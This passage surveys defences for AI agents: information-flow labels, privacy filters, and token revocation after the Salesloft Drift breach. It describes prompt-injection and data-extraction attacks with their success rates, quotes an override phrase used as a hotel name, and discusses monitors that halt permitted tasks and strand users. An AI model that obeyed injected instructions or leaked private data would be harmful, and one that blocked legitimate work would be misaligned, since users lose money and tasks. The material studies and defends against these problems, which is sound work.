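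The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking settings, and prompt injections that try to hijack the agent. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's completion rate as 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026) later ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack. *SecureClaw* presents a competing system, and the adapter may explain part of the difference.

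### FIDES and hidden variables

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, lets the planning model choose each step as it goes. FIDES keeps a label for the model's whole context. If a tool returns data that would make this label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting.

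1. The planning model calls the email tool. The emails are untrusted, so FIDES hides their text in a variable.
2. The planning model asks a quarantined model whether the variable contains a meeting request, and restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. It looks at the answer. If it is yes, it asks the quarantined model to put the date, time and participants in a second variable.
4. It passes the second variable to the calendar tool without seeing what is inside.

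FIDES includes the data's type in the label, because a yes-or-no answer can carry only one bit, while free text can carry instructions. The policy can therefore let untrusted yes-or-no answers influence the agent but block untrusted free text. An email's sender can still cause a false calendar entry, but cannot make the agent forward the user's inbox.

The planning model may also open a variable and read its full contents. The context then becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks consequential actions from then on. The main difference from CaMeL is that CaMeL's planner never reads such data.

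In 2025 tests with GPT-4o, an unprotected agent carried out 152 injected tasks, while FIDES with its policies enforced carried out none. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was a real violation. Without the policies, FIDES still let 21 attacks through, so hiding the data alone did not stop every attack.

The protected agent completed between 41% and 59% of tasks, depending on the setting. A simpler agent that checked the same policies but did not hide data averaged about eight percentage points lower. With OpenAI's o1 model, the advantage grew to 16 points, partly because o1 handled variables better. The tests left out the restriction to yes-or-no answers, so they don't measure how much it helps.

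The perfect security score also depended on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An organisation deploying FIDES would have to decide which fields to distrust without knowing the attacks in advance.

### Plans, memory and the command line

Later systems extend labels to parts of an agent's work that CaMeL and FIDES did not cover. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends them to memory. For example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch a supplier's invoice and keep the details, then on Tuesday asks it to pay. If an attacker has changed the bank account on the invoice, Tuesday's request is genuine and the plan is sensible, but the money would go to the wrong account. SPA stores the account number with its original label and restores that label when a later plan retrieves the number, so the payment fails the check.

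SPA calls its planning model once per request and checks the entire plan before any tool runs. It also gives an action the label of the condition that triggered it, because the action can reveal that condition. For example, if an agent writes to an addiction clinic only when a patient's chart mentions addiction, the message reveals something about the chart even if it contains no text from the chart. FIDES restricts only direct copying of data, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an observer could learn something from the sequence of tool calls.

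If a plan fails, SPA stops, because a model that received the reasons for refusal could keep adjusting the plan until it passed. *CaMeLoT*, which also checks CaMeL's plans in advance, sends the reasons back so that the model can repair the plan, for example by adding a missing approval before a step that disconnects a computer from the network. Repair lets the system complete more tasks but relies more heavily on the policy having no gaps.

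*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) applies labels to the command line, where a single command may open hundreds of files and contact several servers. Nobody can reliably predict these effects from the command's text, so Flowsh tracks which files and servers are used while the command runs and joins their labels. It keeps file changes in a temporary layer until they pass the policy, and it checks each network request before sending it. Even a request to read a web page counts as sending data, because the address can contain a secret.

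*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) takes a different approach with a system called Elba. The agent writes programs in Haskell, a programming language that already had a well-studied IFC library. Elba lowers a model's privileges to those of whatever source it reads, as in the rule that David C relayed, but it can have a subagent do the reading so that only the subagent loses privileges.

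The next table shows how much the labels reduced performance when no person was available to approve exceptions. FIDES is compared with an ordinary agent, and its figures are averages over AgentDojo's four settings. Each of the other systems is compared with the same system without its policies, except Flowsh, which is compared with an agent whose commands ran almost unrestricted.

| System, date and model | Test | Tasks completed under the policies | Tasks completed in the comparison | Successful attacks under the policies |
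|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, May 2025, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 50% | 84% | 0 |
| SPA, August 2026, GPT-5.4 nano | AgentDojo | 29.0% | 53.0% | 0 of 949 |
| SPA, same model | AgentDojo split into several requests | 35.3% | 62.5% | 0.2% |
| Elba, 2026, four models | AgentDojo's Slack tasks, under attack | 40–48% | 67–76% | 0 of 735 per model |
| Flowsh, November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 office tasks | 58.8% | 94.1% | 0 of 40 |
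| Flowsh, same model | Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks | 61.8% | 77.9% | Not tested |

The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence for labels than they seem, because recent models resist AgentDojo's attacks fairly well without them. In SPA's test, only four of the 949 attacks succeeded with label checks switched off. In Zhou and colleagues' test, all four models resisted all 105 standard attacks without policies.

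They therefore also simulated the worst case by making any subagent that read an injection carry it out. Between 114 and 310 of 735 attacks then succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with policies. Kim and colleagues similarly gave the attacker full control of the model's output once the model had read the injected text. These tests are better evidence for labels because the result does not depend on how hard the model is to fool.

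The label checks mostly reduced completion of tasks that used outside data. Flowsh completed all 18 runs in which every input was trusted, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. About half of SPA's runs stopped at the label check, usually because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input. In FIDES's banking tests, many tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

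This is a serious problem for agents in different organisations. When the insurer's agent asks the hospital's agent for a document, the request is supposed to influence what the hospital's agent does. A policy that blocks all outside influence would end the partnership, so the hospital has to decide which influences to allow.

### One agent reads a secret

Label creep can stop useful work even when all the data comes from one organisation. Suppose the hospital's records agent makes five tool calls while preparing a discharge:

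1. Look up the discharge time.
2. Read the patient's psychiatric notes, which only hospital staff may see.
3. Book a follow-up appointment at the hospital's psychiatric clinic.
4. Ask the insurer to cover the ride home.
5. Tell the cleaning contractor when the bed will be free.

Every later call uses the discharge time, but only the third needs the notes. The agent's context contains the notes from the second call onwards, so the last four of the five calls carry the "hospital only" label. The policy therefore refuses the requests to the insurer and the cleaning contractor, although neither request would have mentioned the patient's mental health.

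Now suppose a separate clinic agent makes the second and third calls. The records agent sends it the discharge time, and the clinic agent reads the notes and books the appointment. Only those two calls carry the restrictive label, so the records agent can contact the insurer and the contractor as usual.

The gain disappears if the clinic agent reports back, because a message such as "appointment booked for Tuesday at ten" inherits the label of the notes, and the records agent's label rises when it reads the message. To prevent this, the hospital would have to keep the reply in a variable, as FIDES does, or authorise its release.

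Another approach is to identify the messages that influenced a model's answer, then generate the answer again from those messages alone. Costa and colleagues mention earlier research by Siddiqui and colleagues that does this. The new answer gets a less restrictive label because the model produced it without the other data. Each new answer requires at least one more model call.

### How far better design can go

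*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the arrangement of agents affects label creep. The November study uses a simulation without language models, in which a task consists of up to 20 tool calls spread among the agents. Some calls need the results of others, and some introduce a sensitive label. Any agent that receives sensitive data keeps the label for the rest of the task, and nothing can remove it.

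They compared a mesh, in which every agent can contact every other, with a star, a ring, a hierarchy and five random networks. They also included an ideal network for each task, with a direct link wherever one agent needed another's result and no other links. They measured lost usefulness as the proportion of calls that carried the sensitive label. In the discharge example, that proportion is 80% with one agent and 40% with two.

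Networks with a larger fraction of the possible links between agents lost less usefulness. The rank correlation between this fraction, called density, and lost usefulness was −0.96. In a sparse network, messages pass through agents that don't need them. For instance, the agent at the centre of a star network relays the psychiatric notes and then carries their label into its other work.

The correlation describes only the order of the nine networks, not how much they differ. With four sensitive calls out of 20, the star labelled about five percentage points more calls than the ideal network, the hierarchy four and the ring three, while the mesh matched the ideal. A company would gain something by reorganising its agents, but these differences are modest.

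Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the loss in every arrangement, as with the clinic agent. Using more agents also helped, because each one's context is a separate compartment. However, a mesh of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links to monitor, so 5 agents have 10 links and 20 have 190. Gregory and colleagues note that a sparse random network can perform nearly as well with far fewer links.

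Their measure probably overstates the harm in some cases, since a sensitive label does no damage if the next tool is allowed to receive it. The clinic booking, for example, carries the label and still goes ahead. But even in the ideal networks, which no rearrangement can improve, labels spread to a substantial share of calls. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents will also need declassification.

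Labels that follow data from one agent to the next are practical only if the agents can still complete enough of their tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extended CaMeL to multi-agent systems and tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Protecting each agent separately accounted for most of the drop in completed tasks, and extending the protection across agents generally caused a smaller further drop.

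### Relaxing a label

Declassification and endorsement, the authorised exceptions to the secrecy and trust rules, can allow some of the work that the labels would otherwise block. The hospital might declassify the time of a psychiatric appointment for a patient's general discharge note but keep the name of the clinic restricted. A clerk might endorse a van operator's email address after checking it by telephone.

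A well-placed endorsement can replace many approvals. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a to-do list with ten items. The user has to approve ten separate actions if the agent reads the email as untrusted text, but if the user endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten without asking again. Their agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than FIDES. The user still has to read the list carefully before endorsing it, because the endorsement would also cover a malicious eleventh item.

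Flowsh also needs few human approvals. With approvals allowed, it completed 88.2% of the office tasks with 1.2 requests per completed task. The almost unrestricted agent completed 96.1%, but needed 6.7 requests per task when it had to ask about every action it could not show to be safe. The approver in these tests was simulated and never made a mistake. Real users are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

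Prudentia has no general option for declassification. Kolluri and colleagues preferred to ask about each transfer, reasoning that whether private data may be released depends heavily on the situation. An agent that discloses information for its user also has to judge whether a disclosure suits its purpose, and a list of readers cannot express that judgment.

A narrow release is safer than a permanent change of label. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, ties each release to one sender, one recipient, the exact content and the versions of its source documents. The agent can use the release only once. If someone edits a source document, the hospital has to authorise a new release. *SafeFlow* (2026), which tracks labels across workflows of several agents, holds back high-risk actions until they meet every condition of a fixed release rule.

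Small releases can add up. Suppose the payroll agent from the earlier example may declassify yes-or-no answers about salaries because each carries only one bit. A contractor asks whether Ruth Hallam earns more than $512,000, then keeps halving the remaining range. Ten answers place her salary in one of 1,024 bands, each $1,000 wide. The payroll firm would need to limit the total number of answers as well as the size of each.

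### When the other organisation has its own labels

In all these systems, one owner assigns the labels, writes the policy and runs the software that enforces it. The hospital and the insurer would each have their own labels, policy and software. The hospital can label a message before sending it, but the insurer controls what happens to the label afterwards.

Each organisation should rely on its own labels for its own decisions. The hospital decides whether a document may leave by using a list of recipients it maintains itself, as *Agent libOS* does. The label on an incoming message is only a statement by the sender. If the claims agent marks the van operator's demand for a discharge summary as trusted, that label gives the hospital no reason to trust the demand.

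The hospital could treat everything from the insurer as untrusted except for a few narrow fields that it endorses. For example, it could accept a coverage decision sent as a yes or no in a fixed format, because the insurer is entitled to make that decision. A request for more documents would stay untrusted, so a person would have to approve it.

More detailed labels would help. Costa and colleagues describe integrity labels that list everyone who could have influenced the data, and joining two labels takes the union of their lists. If a message reached the hospital with the label {insurer, booking service, van operator}, the hospital would know that the request might not have originated with the insurer. But the hospital sees the van operator's name only if the insurer's software keeps it in the label. The software has to track the name because a model that rewrites the request in its own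 words will not reliably preserve it.

The two organisations also have to translate their labels. A safe translation *t* must never add a reader:

readers(*t*(*ℓ*)) ⊆ readers(*ℓ*)

Suppose the hospital labels the pick-up address as readable by the hospital, the insurer and the booking service. The insurer has only two labels, "staff only" and "staff and all contractors". The second would let the contractor that analyses prices read the address, so the insurer has to use "staff only". This is safe, but it stops the claims agent from sending the address to the booking service, so no van will come. The insurer needs a third label, or someone with the authority to make an exception. If several organisations each translate labels cautiously, data becomes harder to use at every step.

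A list of readers also does not record who imposed the restrictions. Suppose the claims agent writes a note that combines the operation date from the hospital with the spending limit from the insurance policy. The note's label permits only the hospital and the insurer to read it. If the booking service needs to see the note, the label does not show whose permission is required.

### The decentralised label model

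Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, addressed this problem for programs whose users distrust each other. Their labels contain a separate policy for each owner of the data, and each policy lists the readers that its owner permits. Owners may always read under their own policies. For the claims agent's note, the labels would be:

```
operation date    { hospital: insurer }
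spending limit    { insurer: hospital }
combined note     { hospital: insurer;  insurer: hospital }
```

The join keeps both policies, and a person or program may read the note only if both allow it. Suppose the hospital adds the booking service to its own list:

```
combined note     { hospital: insurer, booking service;  insurer: hospital }
```

The booking service still cannot read the note, because the insurer's policy does not list it as a reader. The hospital and the insurer can each change only their own part of the label. Each can therefore declassify on its own authority without exposing the other's data, and no central administrator has to decide.

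This is a better answer to who may relax a label than any of the agent systems offer. It would also have let the hospital name the van operator as a reader instead of sharing an assessment "for transport", though the two organisations would still need common names for readers. A label can itself reveal information, since a recipient who sees an addiction clinic on a document's list of readers can guess what the document is about.

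The model assumes more about the insurer's computers than the hospital can check. Myers and Liskov designed it so that users could share data with code they did not trust, such as a small program downloaded from the web, and still control where the code sent the data. They used static analysis, in which a tool examines a program without running it, to certify that the program's information flows obey the labels. The user still has to trust both the tool that checks the program and the computer that runs it.

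The hospital cannot confirm that the insurer's computers perform the joins, keep the hospital's policy attached or refuse unauthorised readers. *Agent libOS* does not claim to control what a recipient does with data after delivery. If the insurer removes the label, the hospital's policy no longer restrains anyone, although a contract might give the hospital grounds to sue.

No one can certify a language model by static analysis the way Myers and Liskov certified programs. A plan from CaMeL or SPA is easier to check because it is a short program in which an analyst can treat each model call as mixing all its inputs. This suggests a way to use the decentralised model as intended. The insurer could send the hospital a plan for deciding whether a ride is covered, together with the relevant policy terms. The hospital would check the plan, run it on its own server and return only the decision.

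The chart would then never leave the hospital. But the insurer would have to show the hospital its terms and trust the hospital's server to run the plan honestly, so the same problem would arise in the other direction. The insurer might accept that for a $95 van, but it would probably want to see the records itself for a disputed $60,000 operation.

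## Filters on what a personal assistant may tell other agents

To book a family holiday, an assistant agent has to tell the travel company's agent the dates, the budget and the number of travellers, and perhaps mention an allergy. The files that hold these facts also hold salaries, medical appointments and passport numbers. Formal labels that list permitted readers work poorly here, because the assistant shares with new recipients in every task and often should share only part of a fact, such as the city but not the street of an address.

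### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that a disclosure respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which it takes place. Privacy in this sense is different from secrecy. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy, because health care depends on patients doing so. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, sets out five things that a norm has to specify:

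| Parameter | In the holiday example |
|---|---|
| Sender | The parents' assistant |
| Recipient | A travel company, in its role as organiser of the trip |
| Subject | The parents' daughter |
| Type of information | A strawberry allergy |
| Terms of transmission | For booking restaurants on this trip |

Changing one row can make the disclosure improper. The parents would probably object if the travel company told a life insurer about the allergy, or kept the information to sell advertising. The terms are the easiest row to overlook. Nissenbaum notes that people on a street can see which passers-by are looking at them, but not who is watching through a camera. Defenders of street cameras miss this difference when they point out that any passer-by could have seen the people filmed.

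Contextual integrity is hard to turn into software because many of the norms it relies on are unwritten and vary between cultures. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) reviewed nine works that apply the theory to language models. They found that most had replaced it with a simpler principle, such as sharing as little data as possible, and that "context" usually meant a single task instead of a sphere of life such as education or health care.

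### Choosing the data before the conversation

One of the nine was *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024). It gave an assistant a profile with 26 fields about its user and let an outside party ask one question. That party might be an honest restaurant asking for a phone number, or an attacker who could invent circumstances in which sharing any of the user's information seemed reasonable. In one example, the attacker claimed that aliens had invaded and would attack the Earth unless the assistant revealed the user's age. An attack of this kind reduced the share of private data protected by a Gemini Ultra assistant from 94% to 45%.

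Bagdasarian and colleagues split the work between two models. One reads the user's task and selects the relevant fields before any contact with the restaurant. The other talks to the restaurant and can see only those fields, so a story about aliens can't extract anything else. Protection under attack rose to 97%. If the restaurant has a good reason to ask for more, the assistant passes the request to the user.

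This filter either shares a fact in full or withholds it. A travel company needs to know roughly where its customers live, so the filter would probably share the full address.

### A restricted language for incoming messages

In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) filter both the messages the assistant receives and what it can tell other agents. Their first version used language models for every filter, and they acknowledged that an attacker might in principle fool the one that handled incoming messages. In a 2026 revision, they put a fixed program behind that filter.

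Suppose a travel agent sends a message offering two Berlin hotels, the Marriott at €145 a night and the Hampton Inn at €89. The agent adds that the user seems to work in tech, asks for the employer's name to look for a corporate discount, and asks about the budget.

1. A language model converts the message into named fields, such as `star_rating` and `price_per_night`. It also produces `employer_name_needed` and a note about corporate rates.
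2. A fixed program compares the fields with a specification written for travel. It deletes any field that the specification does not contain, which removes the question about the employer and the sales talk. It also deletes invalid values. A star rating, for example, must be a whole number from one to five.
3. The program replaces names with identifiers such as `hotel_1`. An attacker therefore gains nothing by calling a hotel "Ignore Previous Instructions". When the assistant replies about `hotel_1`, the program puts the real name back.

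The assistant receives the dates, two unnamed hotels with their prices, and a field indicating the agent's request to confirm the budget. A cleverly written message might still mislead the model that converts it, but at worst that model would choose the wrong permitted fields or values, such as a false price or an unnecessary question about diet.

### Less specific data for the assistant

A separate language model rewrites whatever the assistant looks up in the user's files before the assistant sees it. Abdelnabi and colleagues give these examples:

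| In the user's files | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|
| Names, ages and an employer for a family of four | Two adults, one teenager, one child |
| A street address in Paris | Departing from the Paris area |
| Medical check-ups on 10 and 12 June | Not available on 10 and 12 June |
| A budget of €8,000 and a list of past purchases | A budget of €8,000 |
| A passport number | Nothing |

The rewriting model receives the data and a set of written rules, but no part of the conversation, so the travel agent cannot persuade it to make an exception. The travel agent may still be able to manipulate the assistant, but the assistant does not have the passport number. This also helps in long conversations, because the assistant can't reveal a detail it was never given, however many times it is asked. *Say Something Else* (2026) points out that replies that look evasive tend to provoke pointed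 follow-up questions, each of which is another chance to leak.

The isolation depends on the user's own files being trustworthy, which Abdelnabi and colleagues assume, although an inbox can contain prompt injections.

Language models also write the rules. To create the travel language, a model reads sample conversations with honest agents, lists the kinds of information exchanged and the values each can take, and allows free text only for names. For the rules on users' data, a model compares honest conversations with attacks, then writes rules that would permit the sharing in the honest conversations but prevent it in the attacks. Typical rules, which a person can review, are "turn ages into categories" and "block passport details".

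| Task | What performs it | What the outside agent can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Convert an incoming message into fields | Language model | Which permitted fields and values it chooses |
| Check fields and values, replace names | Fixed program | Nothing |
| Make the user's data less specific | Language model following written rules | Nothing, if the files are clean |
| Choose options and write replies | Language model | Its choices, through the permitted fields |
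| Write the language and the rules | Language model, with optional human review | Nothing during the conversation |

Only one row describes a deterministic check of the kind Anderson required. The user's data is protected by a model's judgement, which attackers cannot reach but which can still be wrong.

Of Nissenbaum's five parameters, the rules mainly cover the type of information. They treat the whole travel domain as one recipient, although an airline, unlike a cookery school, may need to know about a wheelchair. They also do not specify what the travel company may do with the data afterwards.

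### The travel tests and ConVerse

The 2025 experiments used GPT-4o and four invented users, with 40 runs for each attack. A malicious travel agent obtained medical data from an ordinary assistant in 70% of runs. Instructions against needless disclosure reduced this to 35%, and combining a filter on the user's data with a model that reviewed the assistant's decisions reduced it to zero. The success rate of attempts to have calendar entries deleted fell from 45% to 22% and then to zero. Upselling within the budget was harder to prevent. Under attack, the assistant bought an average of 1.35 unnecessary extras with instructions alone and 0.40 with every filter running.

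*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) is a later, larger benchmark with 12 invented users who want to plan a trip, buy a home or choose insurance. It contains 611 attacks on privacy and 253 on security, each with a plausible excuse. In one, an estate agent's AI agent suggests cancelling the user's fertility consultation to reduce stress during the house hunt.

Across seven models, the success rate of privacy attacks on the travel tasks ranged from 27.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 88.5% for GPT-5. The success rate of security attacks ranged from 2.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 55.3% for GPT-5. Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more, but this doesn't always hold. Claude Sonnet 4 completed more of its travel plans than Gemini 2.5 Pro and leaked less.

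Attackers' success also depended on the kind of data. When Claude Sonnet 4 handled insurance, attackers obtained irrelevant facts 57.7% of the time, relevant but private ones 83.2%, and excessive detail about facts it needed to share 94.1%. On another benchmark, *PrivacyFlow* (2026) similarly found that most leaks came at steps where the agent completed its task but told recipients more than they were authorised to know.

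Abdelnabi and colleagues ran their revised filters on the same benchmark. These are averages over all three domains:

| Model | Successful privacy attacks, without and with filters | Successful security attacks, without and with filters | Parts of the plan completed under privacy attack, without and with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.9%, 16.8% | 10.7%, 4.2% | 96.3%, 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.9%, 10.2% | 23.9%, 1.0% | 82.8%, 92.9% |
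| GPT-5 | 84.7%, 10.2% | 60.4%, 3.4% | 96.6%, 91.5% |

The filters did little harm on these measures. The quality ratings of the chosen options rose for all three models, though GPT-5 left more of its plans unfinished. In a separate comparison on two of the travel users, an adapted version of AirGapAgent let 67.3% of privacy attacks through, while the new filters let through 5.5%. The gap supports the idea of sharing facts in less detail. The rules also worked for travellers whose data was not used to write them. With GPT-5, attacks against these travellers succeeded 9.1% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the others.

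All the users are fictional, and language models both played the outside agents and judged the results. Two of the three people who built ConVerse also built the filters. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may leak less even without filters.

### What the restricted language gives up

Some of the successes look worse on a close reading. In one test, a travel agent asks for the user's prescriptions, supposedly to check that they are safe for diving and climbing. Without filters, the assistant lists an antidepressant and two other medicines. With filters, the fixed program deletes the question because the travel language has no field for prescriptions. Without access to the request or the medicines, the assistant tells the agent that the user has "no special medical requirements". The judge recorded this as a privacy success, but a real dive operator has good reason to ask about medicines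 and would have received a false assurance.

The filter does less harm in two other examples. In one, an agent asks for an address so that a courier can deliver equipment, and the filtered assistant requests delivery to "the London area". In the other, a user pays €320 a month for insurance, which the rewriting model changes to a range of €100–200. The assistant then asks for quotes of comparable value, so the user may get offers for much less coverage. The judge scored these answers ten and nine out of ten for appropriateness.

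Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter's restricted language may also make fraud harder to spot, because it removes sales talk that might have made the assistant suspicious. An agent can invent a five-star hotel in central Paris for €30 a night and put the offer in valid fields. The researchers suggest checking prices against a trusted source. About three-quarters of the security attacks that still succeeded were of a related kind, in which the agent offered genuine products that the user did not need.

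In most of the remaining privacy failures, the assistant gave more specific details than the benchmark allowed. For instance, it mentioned rock climbing and scuba diving where the benchmark allowed only "high-risk adventure activities". Vague facts can also identify someone when a recipient combines them, as the payroll answers did. For example, a small region may have only one family with a teenager, a wheelchair user and a strawberry allergy.

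The method suits travel and insurance because people can list most of what the parties need to say. Two agents writing software together would need far more free text, and the fixed program can do little with free text except hide it.

### The lost deposit

In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) object to how security engineers measure success. They imagine a user whose assistant may pay a holding deposit on a rented flat and send the documents that the application requires. The user forfeits the deposit if the application does not go through. After the assistant pays, the letting agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification, because of an outdated permission or a malicious prompt. A monitor outside the model detects the violation and ends the process. The user's data are safe, but the user gets an error message, loses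 the deposit and has no flat.

The monitor worked perfectly by the usual standards. Contextual integrity also supports the refusal. Nissenbaum gives tenants sharing financial information with landlords as an example of proper disclosure, but a complete bank history is far more than a landlord needs. Bhatia and Neuman object that the theory doesn't address what the system owes the user after refusing.

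People also lose deposits when no agent is involved, but Bhatia and Neuman answer that a person could negotiate, complain to a manager, or decide to hand over the documents and save the money, whereas the monitor gives the user no such chance. This is a good argument against ending the process, but a weaker one against refusing the disclosure. A monitor could hold back the bank history, keep the application open and ask the user what to do. AirGapAgent's requests to the user worked roughly like this in 2024.

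The restricted language could make this problem worse. If it has no field for biometric identification, the fixed program deletes the request before the assistant sees it, and the application stalls for no apparent reason. The program should therefore notify the user of the deletion outside the assistant's conversation.

Letting the user choose doesn't fully solve the problem either. A dishonest agency could take the deposit and then ask for the biometrics, knowing that a refusal would now cost the applicant money. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, criticises the assumption that people can understand all the relevant facts when they consent, and a deadline on a flat makes that harder. The applicant also can't replace their fingerprints, whereas a lost deposit is a limited loss. The monitor should therefore refuse to share some kinds of data, even if the user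 would agree under pressure.

It would be safer for the assistant to ask the agency for a signed list of required documents first, and pay only if the list was acceptable. The agency could still break its word, but the user would then have evidence for reclaiming the money.

### Trust scores between companies

Bhatia and Neuman also distinguish whether a proposed action meets a fixed rule, such as a payment limit, from whether it is what the user wanted. The first has a definite answer, but the second can only be estimated because nobody can observe the user's intention. They accept the cryptography in Verifiable Intent, a 2026 standard from Mastercard and Google that binds a purchase to an amount, a merchant and a time window, but they think its name is an overstatement.

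Suppose the assistant estimates a 92% chance that the user wants this application to go ahead, and attaches 0.92 to its request. The letting agency's agent can accept the number without checking it. It can try to make its own estimate, but it has not seen the user's instructions. Or it can ask for the evidence, which means reading the user's private conversation with the assistant. Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a score without evidence is worse than no score if the recipient naively trusts it, because it looks like data that can be checked. They want recipients to refuse to act on scores they cannot assess.

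The argument holds for any use of an intention score that would grant permission. Lenders can use credit scores without seeing every bill behind them because they can later compare the scores with who repaid. An intention score can be checked only against complaints and corrections, and users often put up with results they did not ask for without complaining. A recipient could still safely use a low score as a reason for extra checks, because an error would then cause only delay.

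### Assessing the remedies

For scores, Bhatia and Neuman propose either sending a cryptographic summary of the evidence or dropping the score. They do not know whether a summary could be informative without leaking the conversation, so for now the practical advice is to drop the score.

For failures partway through a task, Bhatia and Neuman borrow from databases, where designers have long paired each step of a long process with an action that reverses it. SagaLLM, a planning system for several agents, already includes these reversing actions in its plan. But the letting agency's agent never sees the user's plan, so they would write the reversing action into the access token that authorises the step. A token could then carry an instruction to release money that the agency was only holding. The token couldn't force the agency to comply, and Bhatia and Neuman leave open who would be legally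 responsible. They also concede that no such action recovers a forfeited deposit.

For irreversible losses, Bhatia and Neuman would give the user a short summary before the process stops, covering what is complete, what the system has undone, what is pending and what nobody can undo. This is the most useful of their proposals and probably the easiest to build, but it requires the user to be awake. A user could instead decide in advance, for example, to accept losing up to £300 before sharing biometrics. Bhatia and Neuman also want systems to require more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse, which would reduce interruptions.

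Their last worry is that easy reversals will make developers careless about acting on a guess. They propose that each reversal should permanently lower the reputation of the agent that caused it. Between companies, that reputation would itself be a bare score, although its evidence is more likely to be shared with it because both sides can record and sign a reversal. A signed record still would not establish who made the mistake. They present the carelessness as a hypothesis that nobody has measured in working systems, and the flat rental is also a thought experiment.

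## Revoking access after an agent's credentials are stolen

An organisation that gives an outside agent access to its systems has to be able to revoke that access quickly if someone steals the agent's credentials. In August 2025, an intruder used stolen OAuth tokens to copy customer records and support tickets from companies' Salesforce accounts. The companies had given the tokens to Drift, an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on their websites, and the intruder stole them from Drift's owner, Salesloft. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations.

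### The Salesloft Drift breach

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posts security notices, traces the Drift breach to Salesloft's account at GitHub, a site that stores program code. The intruder had access to that account between March and June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services and took the tokens for customers' connections to other services, without having to deceive Drift's language model.

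*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the campaign, dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder queried support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities, then searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Google judged that the intruder's main aim was to collect such credentials.

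Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, reported that the intruder logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent parts of the next two days counting records and testing how many requests the system would accept. The main theft came on 17 August, when the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. The intruder then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs.

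Salesloft and its partners cut off access in stages. SecurityWeek and Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce, reported when Salesforce disconnected and reconnected Salesloft's other products.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesloft and Salesforce tell Cloudflare that the breach affects it |
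| 25 August | Cloudflare disables Drift's user account and removes all Salesloft software |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the intruder also took tokens for Drift Email, and revokes them; Salesforce announces that it has disconnected all Salesloft products |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce reconnects Salesloft's other products |
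| 16 September | Drift comes back online |

Cloudflare's data was stolen three days before anyone revoked a token, so quicker communication between the companies on 20 August would not have prevented the theft. Earlier notice could still have protected what the data gave access to. Customers had pasted 104 Cloudflare API tokens into support tickets, and Cloudflare could not start looking for them until it knew about the theft. It replaced all 104 and found no sign of misuse. Customers had also pasted in passwords for other companies' systems, which Cloudflare had to ask them to replace because it could not do so itself. Revoking Drift's token had no effect on any of these credentials, because no system recorded a connection between them and that token.

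### Why one revocation does not reach everywhere

The revocation of 20 August was fairly easy because Salesforce alone ran the service that accepted the tokens and could cancel them for every customer. Revoking access through Drift's other connections took longer. The intruder had used Drift Email tokens on 9 August to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and Google revoked those tokens 19 days later. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which Salesloft could not cancel, so each of these customers had to revoke its keys at each service.

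*AI Security* (Kolhe, 2026), an article by an employee of the identity company Okta, argues that more than 700 domains each validated the stolen tokens on its own, with no shared way to learn that a token was compromised. This describes the email tokens and API keys better than the Salesforce tokens, but the general problem is real and has several causes.

Many tokens are self-contained. They carry their own permissions, expiry time and signature, so a service usually checks them using only the issuer's public key, without contacting anyone else. The issuer can mark such a token as revoked in its database, but a service that never looks there will keep accepting it. AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes*, written for research collaborations, therefore treats these tokens as impossible to revoke in practice. Asking the issuer at every request would solve this, but would make the service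 depend on the issuer's server.

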